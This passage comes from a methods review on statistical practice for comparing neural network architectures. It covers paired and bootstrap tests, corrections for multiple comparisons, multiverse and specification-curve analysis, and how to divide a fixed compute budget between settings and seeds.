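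Pairing has a cost when there are few seeds. The exact paired test reverses the signs of the differences in every possible combination, and n pairs allow only 2ⁿ combinations. This limits how small the p-value can be:

| Seeds per architecture | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest two-sided p-value, unpaired exact test | 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |
| Smallest two-sided p-value, paired exact test | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.002 |

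A paired exact test needs at least six seeds to reach the 0.05 significance level, while an unpaired one needs at least four per architecture. Pairing runs that have nothing in common reduces sensitivity without any benefit.

McNemar's test is the usual choice for paired successes and failures, and it uses only the seeds on which the two outcomes differ. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies it to language models trained with random rewards, and treats the seed as the unit of replication because 200 test questions are not 200 independent training runs. In Boesch and Wee's experiment, both training methods used the same network. If their two lists of scores follow the same seed order, six seeds succeeded only with the varied stretch and none succeeded only with four lookups. The test then gives p = 2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03.

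### Resampling seeds and test examples together

A comparison is uncertain both because the researcher trained only some of the possible networks and because the test contains only some of the possible examples. Sellam and colleagues developed a method called the multi-bootstrap to account for both. They published it with MultiBERTs, their set of 25 pretrained networks, which lets other researchers study variation across pretraining seeds without paying for 25 runs of about four and a half days on 16 specialized chips. The procedure works as follows:

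1. Make a table with a row for each seed and a column for each test example, and enter the network's score on that example in each cell.
2. Draw as many seeds as the table contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Draw the same number of test examples as in the original test in the same way.
4. Average the scores for the chosen seeds and examples.
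5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, such as 1,000. The middle 95% of the averages gives a confidence interval.

In this invented table, 1 means a correct answer:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Seed 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Seed 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The overall average is 0.67. Suppose one repetition draws seeds 2, 2 and 3 and examples 1, 1, 3 and 4. On those examples, seed 2 scores 0.25 and seed 3 scores 1. Seed 2 counts twice, so the average for that repetition is 0.50.

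To compare two architectures, the researcher repeatedly draws the same examples for both but separate seeds for each, and records the first architecture's average score minus the second's. If the runs are paired, both architectures also get the same seeds. The fraction of repetitions in which the difference is negative gives a one-sided p-value for the claim that the first architecture scores higher. If each pretrained network has several fine-tuning runs, the researcher averages their scores before drawing seeds.

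Sellam and colleagues also pretrained 25 new BERTs from scratch on the swapped-pronoun sentences and compared them with the 25 that had only received extra training. The average bias was about 0.06 lower in the new networks, but the strength of the evidence depended on what they resampled:

| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Test examples only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Resampling only the seeds would have shown a clear effect, but the test covered just 60 occupations, and another 60 might have given a different result. Sellam and colleagues resampled occupations rather than the 720 individual sentences because they calculated bias by occupation. On a test like HANS, where a model tends to get sentences from the same template all right or all wrong, it would also make sense to resample whole templates if the claim extends to other kinds of sentence.

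The multi-bootstrap is reliable only with enough seeds and examples. If all five runs of an architecture score zero, every resample also scores zero and the interval has zero width, although the exact calculation allows a success rate of up to 45%. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) adapts resampling to comparisons with about three paired seeds, where a similar problem arises. If all three differences are positive, every resampled average is also positive, but three differences would all have the same sign a quarter of the time even if the methods were equally good.

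### Averages that jump between model sizes

Success rates also help explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as networks grow. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 transformers of each size to add reversed numbers of up to 35 digits with index hints, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs formed one cluster that generalized well and another that did not. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually.

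An invented example shows how this can happen. Successful runs always score 90% and failed runs 5%, and only the success rate changes:

| Network size | Small | Medium | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30% | 45% | 55% | 70% |
| Mean score | 31% | 43% | 52% | 65% |
| Median score | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% |

The median rises by 85 points between the medium and large networks, although the success rate rises by only ten. Someone who trained one network of each size could see a jump between any two sizes, or none. The median can also exaggerate the difference between two architectures if one has a success rate just below half and the other just above.

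Changes in the success rate can make larger networks look worse. Zhao and colleagues trained networks of different widths on a counting task, with 250 seeds per width. As width increased, average accuracy fell and then rose. Average accuracy among successful runs improved throughout, so the dip came from a lower success rate.

Some jumps do reflect an abrupt change. On question formation, with 80 seeds per condition, average accuracy rose from near 0% to about 80% when the centre-embedded share of copied statements reached 10%. Runs in that condition either followed the linear rule or scored 80% to 100%, so the share of successful runs must have jumped, at least between the mixtures tested. On addition, the change from two layers to three was also abrupt, and Zhao and colleagues interpret it as the point at which the network becomes large enough to learn the task.

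Architectures with the same average accuracy can also behave very differently. When 90% of the copied statements were centre-embedded, three-layer transformers clustered around 70% accuracy and few reached 100%. Most six-layer transformers reached 100%, but some scored 0%. If seven in ten six-layer runs had learned the hierarchical rule and the rest the linear one, both depths would have averaged about 70%, even though most three-layer networks had not fully learned either rule.

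Scoring can create false clusters, for example when an answer counts only if every digit is right. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by measuring loss instead of accuracy, and the clusters remained. For question formation, they also used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the scores depart from the best-fitting single-peaked distribution, and confirmed that the scores had more than one peak. They found similar clusters in a language model with half a billion weights after resetting its last layer and training it further on news and multiple-choice questions. A model three times as large learned to answer in the required format with every seed.

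### Many comparisons

Studies of inductive bias often compare several architectures on several tasks. Even if the architectures do not differ, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. Holm's correction limits this chance to 5%. With m tests, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/m, the next at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. The first p-value above its limit and all larger ones count as not significant. For p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, the first two limits are 0.0125 and 0.0167, so only the first result is significant.

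Boesch and Wee discuss four comparisons for that experiment, and Holm's correction raises the p-value for the comparison of 1 success with 7 from 0.02 to 0.08. Their results on longer sequences are stronger. All six runs succeeded when they lengthened the irrelevant stretch only while the network remained accurate, and all six failed when they lengthened it on a fixed schedule (p = 0.002).

The correction for multiple tests depends on how the tests are grouped. *Probe with Participation Trophies* divides 290 tests into seven families, the smallest with 10 tests and the largest with 150. If the smallest p-value in a family were 0.001, it would be significant in the family of 10 but not in the family of 150, where the limit is 0.0003. Researchers should therefore define the families before they see the results. Reveron-Fonseca counted a planned comparison that he never ran, which made his correction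 stricter.

### Differences large enough to support a claim about bias

With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose two architectures differ by 2 points on average and each has a standard deviation of 17 points. With 1,000 runs each, p is about 0.009, but a random run of the better architecture beats a random run of the other only 53% of the time. Few people would call that a difference in inductive bias. Bouthillier and colleagues propose accepting one method as better only if it has a high enough probability of beating the other when each is run once. By contrast, if two architectures had success rates of 70% and 10%, the first would succeed where the second failed in 63% of random pairs of runs, and the reverse would happen in 3%.

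The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant difference as evidence that two architectures are alike. With the harder task and a gradually lengthening stretch, 9 of Boesch and Wee's 10 recurrent networks succeeded, as did 7 of their 10 attention networks with rotary positions. They rightly decline to rank the two. But the results don't show that the success rates are similar either, because a 95% interval for the difference runs from about 16 points in favour of attention to 51 points in favour of the recurrent network.

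Researchers can avoid both mistakes by deciding in advance how large a difference would matter. Reveron-Fonseca required an average advantage of at least 15 points, a corrected p-value below 0.05 and a confidence interval entirely above zero. This is stricter than a significance test alone, but the true advantage could still be well below 15 points. For example, an observed advantage of 16 points with an interval from 2 to 30 would pass. To establish that the true advantage is at least 15 points, the whole interval would have to lie above 15.

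A large and statistically significant difference between architectures can still be attributed to the wrong cause. In Reveron-Fonseca's pilot, the LSTM beat the perceptron by 17 to 42 points with all three seeds, and the later runs confirmed a gap of 25 points. The LSTM could keep track of elapsed time, which helped because each attempt ended after 32 steps and faster success earned a larger reward. The gap looked like a clear benefit of memory, but a perceptron of the LSTM's size that received the step number as an input came within 3.3 points of the LSTM on new maps. The extra size alone made no measurable difference.

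## Multiverse and specification-curve analysis

A comparison of two architectures usually uses one training length, one learning rate, one input format and one data set, though the researcher could have justified several others. A complete set of these choices is called a specification. A multiverse analysis repeats the study under many defensible specifications to find out which ones support its conclusion.

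### A psychology study under 210 sets of choices

The method comes from psychology. Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, reanalysed two surveys of 275 and 502 women. The original researchers had reported that single women were less religious and less socially conservative at the fertile time of their menstrual cycle, while women in relationships showed the opposite pattern.

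To get from questionnaires to that result, a researcher has to decide which days count as fertile (five options), how to estimate the start of the next period (two options in the first survey, three in the second), who counts as single (three), whether to exclude irregular cycles (three) and whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates (two). Where possible, Steegen et al. took the alternatives from other papers by the same researchers. Removing inconsistent combinations left 120 specifications for the first survey and 210 for the second.

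| Outcome | Original p-value | Specifications with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, first survey | 0.012 | 6% |
| Religiosity, second survey | 0.004 | 42% |
| Fiscal attitudes | Not significant | 8% |
| Social attitudes | 0.001 | 49% |
| Voting preference | 0.004 | 46% |
| Donation preference | 0.002 | 57% |

For social attitudes, the result depended mostly on how Steegen et al. classified women who chose one ambiguous answer in the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner". The effect was almost always significant when these women were counted as single, and never when they were counted as being in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed this choice and reduced the number of specifications to 40 and 70. Preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) would not have exposed the problem, because it commits the researcher to one combination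 of choices without showing what results the others would give.

### The specification curve and its joint test

It isn't obvious what to conclude when 49% of specifications give a significant result. Steegen et al. offer no threshold and suggest averaging the p-values as a first step. In 2020, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson published a related method, specification-curve analysis, that includes a formal test. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, quote its three steps, which are roughly as follows:

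1. Identify the specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant.
2. Plot all the results so that readers can see which choices matter. The plot usually sorts the effects by size and marks the options behind each one.
3. Test all the specifications jointly.

The third step is necessary because the specifications analyse the same data. If chance produces a large effect under one specification, it will probably do so under similar ones too. When there is no real effect, about 5% of specifications should be significant on average, but that average could come from many data sets in which no specifications are significant and a few in which 40% are.

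In a randomized experiment, researchers can see what results chance alone would produce by shuffling the treatment and control labels, which removes any real effect. They run every specification on the shuffled data and record a summary, such as the median effect or the share of significant results. After many shuffles, the joint p-value is the fraction of shuffles in which the summary was at least as extreme as in the real data. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) mentions bootstrapping (resampling, as in the multi-bootstrap) as another way to run the test.

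Simonsohn and colleagues applied their method to a report that hurricanes with feminine names cause more damage and found that the result did not hold up under alternative specifications.

### Learning the whole space instead of the optimum

Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, proposed applying multiverse analysis to hyperparameters by reporting results for every reasonable setting. This is harder than in psychology because each new specification of a neural network experiment usually requires training new networks, whereas reanalysing a survey 210 times takes little computation. A learning rate can also take any value in a range, so researchers can't test every possible value.

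Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, therefore trained networks at a limited number of settings and used a Gaussian process to estimate the rest. A Gaussian process predicts the result at an untried setting x from the results at similar settings, and gives each prediction a variance:

prediction = kᵀ(K + Σ)⁻¹y

variance = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + Σ)⁻¹k

Here y contains the results so far, K the assumed similarity between each pair of tried settings, k the similarity between x and each tried setting, and Σ the noise. Suppose one noiseless trial gave a result 10 points above average, and every setting has a similarity of 1 to itself. For an untried setting with a similarity of 0.8 to the first, the prediction is 8 points above average and the variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. With a similarity of 0.1, the prediction is 1 point above average and the variance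 is 0.99, so the trial gives almost no information about that setting.

The procedure starts with settings spread evenly over the space, fits the Gaussian process, chooses a new batch of settings, and repeats. Ordinary tuning programs choose settings that are likely to score well. Bell and colleagues instead chose the setting that would leave the least total variance across the whole space:

next x = the setting that minimizes ∫ σ²(p, given the trials so far and x) dp,

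where the integral covers every setting p. The results y do not appear in the variance formula. They affect the choice only through the fitted measure of similarity, so the rule sends trials to poorly explored areas whether or not those areas look promising.

Bell and colleagues compared the two approaches by tuning two hyperparameters of a support vector machine that classified tumours as benign or malignant. Each approach added 23 trials to the same initial set. The results from the tuning rule suggested a single good region. Those from the other rule revealed a long plateau, where almost any value of one hyperparameter worked if the other changed with it. The second rule spent more trials in unpromising areas, but its best accuracy was similar and its results showed much more clearly which settings worked.

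### Adam against gradient descent

Their first case study concerned a 2017 claim by Wilson and colleagues that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, generalizes better than Adam. Two later replications had found that the advantage disappeared after tuning ε, a small constant in Adam's formula:

step = −α m / (√v + ε).

Here α is the learning rate, m a running average of the gradient and v a running average of its square.

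Bell and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs with each optimizer and recorded SGD's accuracy minus Adam's. They tested three batches of 32 settings, with learning rates between 0.0001 and 1 and Adam's ε between 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁴. SGD did better over a wide range of learning rates above 0.001. Adam did better below that range and apparently also at the highest rates, where the predictions were less certain.

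The learning rate alone accounted for about 99% of the variance in the predicted difference, and ε for almost none. To test whether the two interact, they calculated a Bayes factor:

B = P(results | the effects add) / P(results | the effects interact).

B was 2,635, which is very strong evidence against an interaction.

However, the two optimizers shared a learning rate in every comparison. Adam divides its step by a running estimate of the gradient's magnitude, so the same learning rate can produce steps of very different size in the two optimizers. The result of the comparison would therefore depend heavily on the learning rate even if both optimizers did equally well at their own best rates. Bell and colleagues suggest that the choice of optimizer may make little difference when the learning rate is appropriate. But their multiverse shows only how the winner changes when both use the same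 rate, which is a narrower question than which optimizer is better.

The result for ε also doesn't refute the replications. The sensitivity figures are averages over the whole search space, so a small region where ε matters would hardly affect them. When ε is much larger than √v, the denominator in Adam's update is almost constant and Adam behaves like SGD with momentum. A search that stops at ε = 10⁻⁴ may not include values that large.

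### Large batches and weak evidence

In the second case study, Bell and colleagues tested whether training with large batches makes networks generalize worse, as several researchers had reported. Others had found that raising the learning rate along with the batch size prevents the problem. Bell and colleagues varied the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.32 and the batch size from 16 to 8,192, using three convolutional architectures and three image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They discarded every network with less than 99% training accuracy.

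| Stage | Trials |
|---|---|
| Started | 224 |
| Failed to converge | 9 |
| Converged but had less than 99% training accuracy | 115 |
| Kept for analysis | 100 |
| Kept, but with at most 1% test accuracy (all on Tiny ImageNet) | 22 |
| Kept, from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 78 |

On the two CIFAR datasets, the fitted model showed a plateau of good accuracy where the learning rate and batch size rose together. Accuracy fell when either was too large for the other. Bell and colleagues conclude that the two settings interact and that the results support raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. They also conclude that large batches do not consistently reduce accuracy once the learning rate is taken into account.

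The statistical evidence for the interaction is weak. The Bayes factor (B) was 0.58, so the results were 1.7 times as likely with an interaction as without one. Someone who began with even odds should end up about 63% confident that there is an interaction. Without Tiny ImageNet, B was 0.34, which would raise this to 75%. Statisticians often treat a ratio below 3 as barely worth mentioning. Bell and colleagues planned to keep sampling until the Bayes factor was conclusive.

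The exclusions are a bigger concern, because they removed 124 of the 224 trials. A training-accuracy rule makes sense for comparing how well networks generalize after fitting their data. But training accuracy depends on the learning rate and batch size, so the rule removes more trials from some parts of the space than from others, and the shape of the plateau may partly reflect which trials were left. Another researcher could reasonably have chosen 95%, 99.9% or no threshold, so a multiverse analysis should have varied this choice too.

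Bell and colleagues attribute the Tiny ImageNet results to overfitting, but overfitted networks usually do much better than the 0.5% accuracy that guessing would give on 200 categories. A fault in the test data seems at least as likely. That leaves 78 useful trials for six combinations of architecture and image collection, or 13 each on average. The model can share information between combinations, but there are still too few trials to show that the learning rate should rise in proportion to the batch size rather than, for example, its square root.

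### A worked multiverse for two architectures

Both case studies trained one network per setting and assumed that noise was equally large in every setting. That assumption would be poor for the grammar tasks, where the spread between runs depends on the data, so it is safer to train several seeds per specification and compare success rates.

Suppose the claim is that transformer architecture a has a stronger bias toward the hierarchical rule than transformer architecture b. The researcher varies the training length, learning rate, positional encoding and share of centre-embedded sentences among the copied statements, with two options for each, giving 16 specifications. With 20 seeds per architecture, these require 320 runs, since each run can provide a checkpoint at each training length. This works only if the learning rate doesn't follow a schedule tied to the planned length. In the invented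 results below, the effect is a's success rate minus b's, in percentage points.

| Effect | Steps | Learning rate | Positional encoding | Centre-embedded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +45 | 300,000 | 0.0001 | Rotary | 90% |
| +40 | 300,000 | 0.001 | Rotary | 90% |
| +35 | 300,000 | 0.0001 | Absolute | 90% |
| +30 | 300,000 | 0.001 | Absolute | 90% |
| +25 | 300,000 | 0.0001 | Rotary | 100% |
| +20 | 300,000 | 0.0001 | Absolute | 100% |
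| +20 | 300,000 | 0.001 | Absolute | 100% |
| +10 | 300,000 | 0.001 | Rotary | 100% |
| +5 | 50,000 | 0.001 | Rotary | 90% |
| −5 | 50,000 | 0.001 | Absolute | 100% |
| −5 | 50,000 | 0.001 | Rotary | 100% |
| −10 | 50,000 | 0.001 | Absolute | 90% |
| −15 | 50,000 | 0.0001 | Rotary | 100% |
| −20 | 50,000 | 0.0001 | Absolute | 100% |
| −25 | 50,000 | 0.0001 | Rotary | 90% |
| −30 | 50,000 | 0.0001 | Absolute | 90% |

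Architecture a is ahead in nine of the 16 specifications, by 7.5 points on average. From those two figures alone, one might conclude that a has a slight preference for the hierarchical rule, but the sorted table shows a different pattern. To find the choice responsible, the researcher can change one option at a time, which gives eight pairs of specifications for each choice:

| Choice | Average change in the effect | Pairs in which the sign flips |
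|---|---|---|
| 300,000 steps instead of 50,000 | +41 | 7 of 8 |
| 90% centre-embedded instead of 100% | +7.5 | 1 of 8 |
| Learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.0001 | +6 | 1 of 8 |
| Rotary encoding instead of absolute | +5 | 1 of 8 |

Training length decides the sign of the effect in every specification except one, where the effect is +5, or one run in 20. The other three choices each flip the sign only once, and each flip involves that specification. The results suggest that b learns the hierarchical rule more often than a early in training and less often later. The higher learning rate cuts b's average early lead from 22.5 points to about 4, as we would expect if a were merely slower. The late difference varies with the data mix, averaging 37.5 points with 90% centre-embedded statements and about 19 with 100%.

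Each effect is imprecise, with a standard error of √(2 × 0.25/20), or about 16 points, if success rates are near 50%. Averaging the eight effects at one training length reduces the standard error to 5.6 points. The average effect is 28 points at 300,000 steps and −13 points at 50,000, so both averages differ clearly from zero.

For a joint test, the researcher would shuffle the labels a and b among the 40 runs in each of the eight training conditions, keeping each run's two checkpoints together. The overall average effect of 7.5 points would probably not be significant, because the early and late effects partly cancel out. But the average absolute effect would show that the architectures differ, and a separate test at each training length would also show the direction of the difference at that length.

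### When specifications are not equally good

Del Giudice and Gangestad object that a multiverse can hide a good analysis among bad ones. If a study involves five choices with two options each, and one option is clearly better for each choice, only one of the 32 specifications (about 3%) is fully justified. With three options each, the figure falls to 0.4%. The median effect then mostly reflects unjustified analyses.

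A multiverse analysis of technology use and adolescent well-being included more than 15,000 measures made from parts of questionnaires. One full questionnaire had 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80, where 1 means no measurement noise. Using only one to four of those items would reduce reliability to between 0.14 and 0.39. Noisier measures tend to give smaller effects, so including thousands of them could make a real effect look fragile.

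They therefore sort choices into three types. In Type E choices, the options are equivalent in principle, and a multiverse should include them all. In Type N choices, some options are better or answer a different question, so the researcher should drop the worse ones or analyse them separately. In Type U choices, nobody knows whether the options are equivalent, and the analysis should be openly exploratory.

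In the worked example, training length is Type N, because the shorter length tests which architecture learns the rule sooner and the longer one tests which learns it more often in the end. The researcher should draw a separate curve of eight specifications for each length and not average across the two. Positional encoding is closer to Type U. The researcher should drop any learning rate at which neither architecture can fit the training data. If only one architecture fails, the researcher should report that failure separately.

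The classification itself can be controversial. Linde and colleagues had trouble deciding whether several text-classification methods were equivalent. The original study had chosen the method with the highest test-set score, which suggests Type N. Linde and colleagues treated the methods as Type E because that score doesn't measure whether a method's errors fall evenly across the groups being compared. Their choice seems reasonable, but it shows that researchers using the framework must justify their classifications without a standard for which reasons are good enough.

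### Manipulating the boundaries

A researcher can also influence the result, without changing either architecture, by choosing which specifications to include. Suppose the worked example had a third training length. If it were 400,000 steps and the results matched those at 300,000, architecture a would be ahead in 17 of 24 specifications, by 14 points on average. If it were 40,000 steps and the results matched those at 50,000, a would be ahead in only 10 of 24, by less than one point on average.

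In an extreme example from Linde and colleagues, someone calculates the mean of a billion numbers a million times, each time leaving out a different number close to the mean. The million results would agree almost perfectly, but their agreement wouldn't show whether more important choices affect the result. Adding poor specifications instead exaggerates uncertainty. Linde and colleagues cite a political science study with 3.6 billion specifications, which Katrin Auspurg criticized for this because most of the specifications were inferior.

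Bell and colleagues reply that choosing the bounds of a space is more principled than choosing a single point in it, and that stating the bounds lets others challenge or extend them. Steegen et al. also accept that the choice is subjective but consider reporting a single specification much more misleading. Both replies are persuasive arguments for publishing the full table, but they don't justify quoting a percentage of specifications as if it were a probability. That percentage depends on the bounds, whereas the finding that training length flips the sign would hold with either addition in the example.

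Other people can also help decide which specifications to include. Linde and colleagues recommend that independent experts review the list before the analysis begins. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis* (2025) proposes collecting the options from many researchers, and demonstrates the method in a multilingual study of how words prime related words. For a comparison of architectures, the people consulted should include advocates of each one, who are likely to know which settings would put it at a disadvantage.

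Cost is a more practical objection to multiverse analysis. Bell and colleagues' experiments took 1,138 GPU hours in total and cost about $775, but they used small networks and trained only one per setting. Fitting a Gaussian process reduces the number of settings researchers need to test, and they can also draw specifications at random or test only the few choices most likely to matter. A result that holds only under known conditions can still be useful, so Bell and colleagues go too far when they say that money spent on results that don't hold up is wasted anyway.

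### Later uses

*Mapping the Multiverse of Latent Representations* (Wayland, Coupette and Rieck, 2024) applies multiverse analysis to the internal representations that networks form of their inputs. The choices that vary can include architecture, hyperparameters, optimizer, random seed and data. The method describes the geometric shape of each network's representations, then measures how much that shape varies when one choice changes and the others stay fixed. This could show that architecture affects representations more than the seed does, but it would not show which of two rules a network has learned.

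Linde and colleagues reran a study of German politicians' language, which had found more signs of warmth and cooperation in left-leaning parties. They combined different classifiers, training data, sentence samples and statistical models into 960 specifications. The classifiers included support vector machines, fine-tuned transformers and prompted language models. Most estimates had the same direction as the original, but their size depended partly on the classifier.

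Their analysis also found failures that publications rarely report. One fine-tuned transformer failed completely in 36 cases, and one language model left more than half of the sentences unclassified in every specification. The missing classifications were unevenly spread across parties, so leaving them out could bias the comparison. Omitting failed training runs can also bias a comparison of architectures, so a specification curve should mark them.

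Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, offer a guide to the method for several disciplines. None of these works tests a claim about architectural bias. Linde and colleagues varied the type of model, but they used the models only to measure political language. Warstadt and colleagues' inoculation experiment came closer in that it varied several choices in combination. But all of its networks were versions of RoBERTa, so it showed how one architecture's preference changes and did not compare architectures.

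## Designing a comparison under a fixed compute budget

Few researchers have enough compute for a multiverse analysis with many seeds per specification. Someone who can run each architecture 60 times has to decide what to vary, and the right choice depends on the claim. The best order is to word the claim first, then fix the success threshold and the rules for stopping and choosing settings. The next steps are to run a positive control (a case in which the network ought to succeed), run a pilot to measure variance, and divide the remaining runs between settings and seeds.

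### Wording the claim and fixing the rules

| Claim | What to vary | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture a can learn rule X | Anything, including hyperparameters | One run that follows X, checked on new test items |
| Under recipe r, a learns X more often than b | Seeds | Both success rates under r |
| a learns X more often than b across reasonable recipes | Recipes and seeds | Average success rates over recipes drawn from a stated range |

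Das and colleagues conclude from their work on initial weights that a trained network's bias is a property of the whole training procedure. A claim about the architecture alone is therefore a claim of the third type, and training one recipe with 60 seeds can't support it.

For question formation, the researcher might count a run as successful if, after 300,000 steps, it forms at least 80% of the withheld questions correctly. The plan should also cover runs that are still changing at that point. For example, if accuracy has changed by more than 10 percentage points over the last 50,000 steps in more than a tenth of either architecture's runs, every run of both architectures continues for another 100,000 steps, because extending only the architecture that is behind would favour it.

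### Choosing settings without out-of-distribution data

Some claims concern how well a network would generalize if its developers had no examples of the new distribution. The researcher then can't use such examples to choose hyperparameters or checkpoints. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied this problem with images from several domains, such as photographs and cartoons. They trained on all the domains but one and tested on the last, using nine training methods and seven image collections. For each method they tried 20 random hyperparameter settings and chose among them in three ways:

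- **Training-domain validation** picks the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out** withholds each training domain in turn, picks the setting with the best average accuracy on the withheld domains, and retrains on all of them.
- **Oracle selection** picks the setting with the highest accuracy on images from the test domain. To limit this advantage, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz checked each setting only once, after a fixed number of steps.

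The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which is designed to learn features that predict the label in the same way in every domain. In the coloured digits, the relation between image and label differs between domains.

| Selection method | Coloured digits, ordinary | Coloured digits, IRM | All seven collections, ordinary | All seven collections, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
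| Training-domain validation | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Oracle | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

On the coloured digits, IRM leads by almost 12 points with oracle selection, which uses information that a developer wouldn't have, and has no lead with training-domain validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to choose its settings and label oracle results as such. No training method beat the average for ordinary training by more than a point with any of the three selection methods.

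They also repeated the entire study three times with new hyperparameter settings, initial weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in all. Repeating only the chosen setting with new seeds would not have shown whether a method had won because of a lucky hyperparameter search.

Neither of the first two selection methods helps if the training set is fully ambiguous. As with tuning, it is then better to report results for all the settings that fit the training data.

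### A preregistered comparison with a failed control

In *Constant-Memory Recall*, Larson (2026) preregistered a success threshold and a margin. The task was associative recall with 32 pairs, where guessing randomly among the values would give 3.1% accuracy. Larson trained three networks, each with about 14 million weights, using three seeds per network: a variant of DeltaNet that stores associations in a matrix, a recurrent network whose state is a single vector, and a transformer.

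The main comparison required the DeltaNet variant to exceed 9.4%, three times the chance level, and the 95% interval for its lead over the vector network to lie entirely above 30 points. The DeltaNet variant averaged 99.95% and the vector network 3.4%, with an interval of 95.8 to 97.3 points for the lead. Three seeds were enough only because the results were nearly identical across seeds. If the standard deviation of the paired differences had been 17 points, the interval would have extended 42 points either side of the mean, and the average lead would have had to exceed 72 points.

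The transformer averaged 2.8%. Larson then tried larger transformers, another learning rate and up to 60,000 steps instead of 20,000. None of the 11 configurations passed the threshold with any of three seeds, and a preregistered stopping rule ended the search before the twelfth. Okpekpe and Orvieto had found that two-layer transformers solved a different version of associative recall across a wide range of learning rates. The failure is therefore more likely due to this task or training recipe than to a limit of attention, but Larson did not find the cause.

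This failure greatly limits what the comparison can show. Larson also tested transformers with limited memory to see how much they needed to match the DeltaNet variant, but that can't be measured when the transformer fails even with all its memory available. Larson rightly claims no advantage in efficiency. The vector network is a poor control too, since it had one sixty-fourth of the DeltaNet variant's memory and a different update rule. The DeltaNet variant's keys also included a fixed random vector for each token. Giving the transformer similar vectors would test whether they made the task easier to learn.

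A positive control is most useful before the main runs. Here, the researcher could first have trained each architecture on two or four pairs, then on more. If the transformer had failed even with two, the researcher would have known to look for a fault in the code or training recipe. If it had failed only at some larger number, the comparison could have started there. Control tasks for individual features serve the same purpose in experiments with ambiguous data.

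The researcher should also check that the input contains enough information to determine the answer. In another of Larson's experiments, the networks had to follow a chain of pairs for one or two steps, but the code never included the number of steps in the input. Three of nine DeltaNet runs still passed the preregistered threshold, with accuracies between 33% and 48%. Larson reports that these scores can't show whether the network followed the requested number of steps.

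### Piloting for variance

A pilot with three seeds estimates the standard deviation too imprecisely to be much use for planning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimates a standard deviation of 4.4 points from three runs, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. A standard deviation of 27.7 would require about 40 times as many runs as one of 4.4 for the same precision.

The pilot should include several settings as well as several seeds, because the next step uses the variance across each. Ten settings with two seeds each would be a reasonable start. The researcher can keep these runs in the main analysis if they affected only the number of further runs, not the threshold or the range of settings.

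### More settings or more seeds

Suppose the researcher draws m settings at random from the stated range and trains k seeds at each. The variance of the estimated average score is

Var(mean) = σ_h²/m + σ_s²/(mk),

where σ_h is the standard deviation between settings and σ_s is the standard deviation between seeds at the same setting. The table divides 60 runs in several ways, with σ_h at 10 points and σ_s at 17, the figure for BERT on subject-object swaps.

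| Settings | Seeds per setting | Variance from settings | Variance from seeds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 2.5 points |
| 30 | 2 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 2.9 points |
| 12 | 5 | 8.3 | 4.8 | 3.6 points |
| 6 | 10 | 16.7 | 4.8 | 4.6 points |
| 1 | 60 | 100.0 | 4.8 | 10.2 points |

The contribution from seeds depends only on the total number of runs, so repeating seeds at the same setting reduces it no more than running new settings does. Using more settings also reduces the contribution from settings. The estimate is therefore most precise with 60 different settings, even though results vary more between seeds than between settings.

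How the runs are divided between settings and seeds matters less when results vary much more across seeds than across settings. If each run scores either 0% or 100%, σ_s can be close to 50 points. The standard error is then 6.6 points with 60 settings and 7.6 with six.

Some repeated seeds are still necessary, because with one run per setting the researcher can't tell a bad setting from an unlucky seed. Suppose half of all runs learn the hierarchical rule. This could happen because every setting succeeds half the time, or because half the settings always succeed and the others never do. With two seeds per setting, the runs would disagree in about half the settings in the first case and in none in the second. Using 30 settings with two seeds each reduces precision by only 0.3 points and clearly distinguishes these cases.

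More repetition makes sense if each new setting has its own cost, such as tuning or generating data. The most efficient number of seeds is then roughly

k = (σ_s/σ_h) × √(cost of preparing a setting / cost of a run).

If preparing a setting takes as much compute as nine runs, this gives about five seeds per setting. If the claim concerns a single recipe, all 60 runs should use that recipe. Differences between settings then don't matter, and the standard error is 2.2 points.

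When both architectures use the same settings, a setting that is bad for both has little effect on the difference between them. The researcher should then replace σ_h with the standard deviation of that difference across settings, and double the seed variance.

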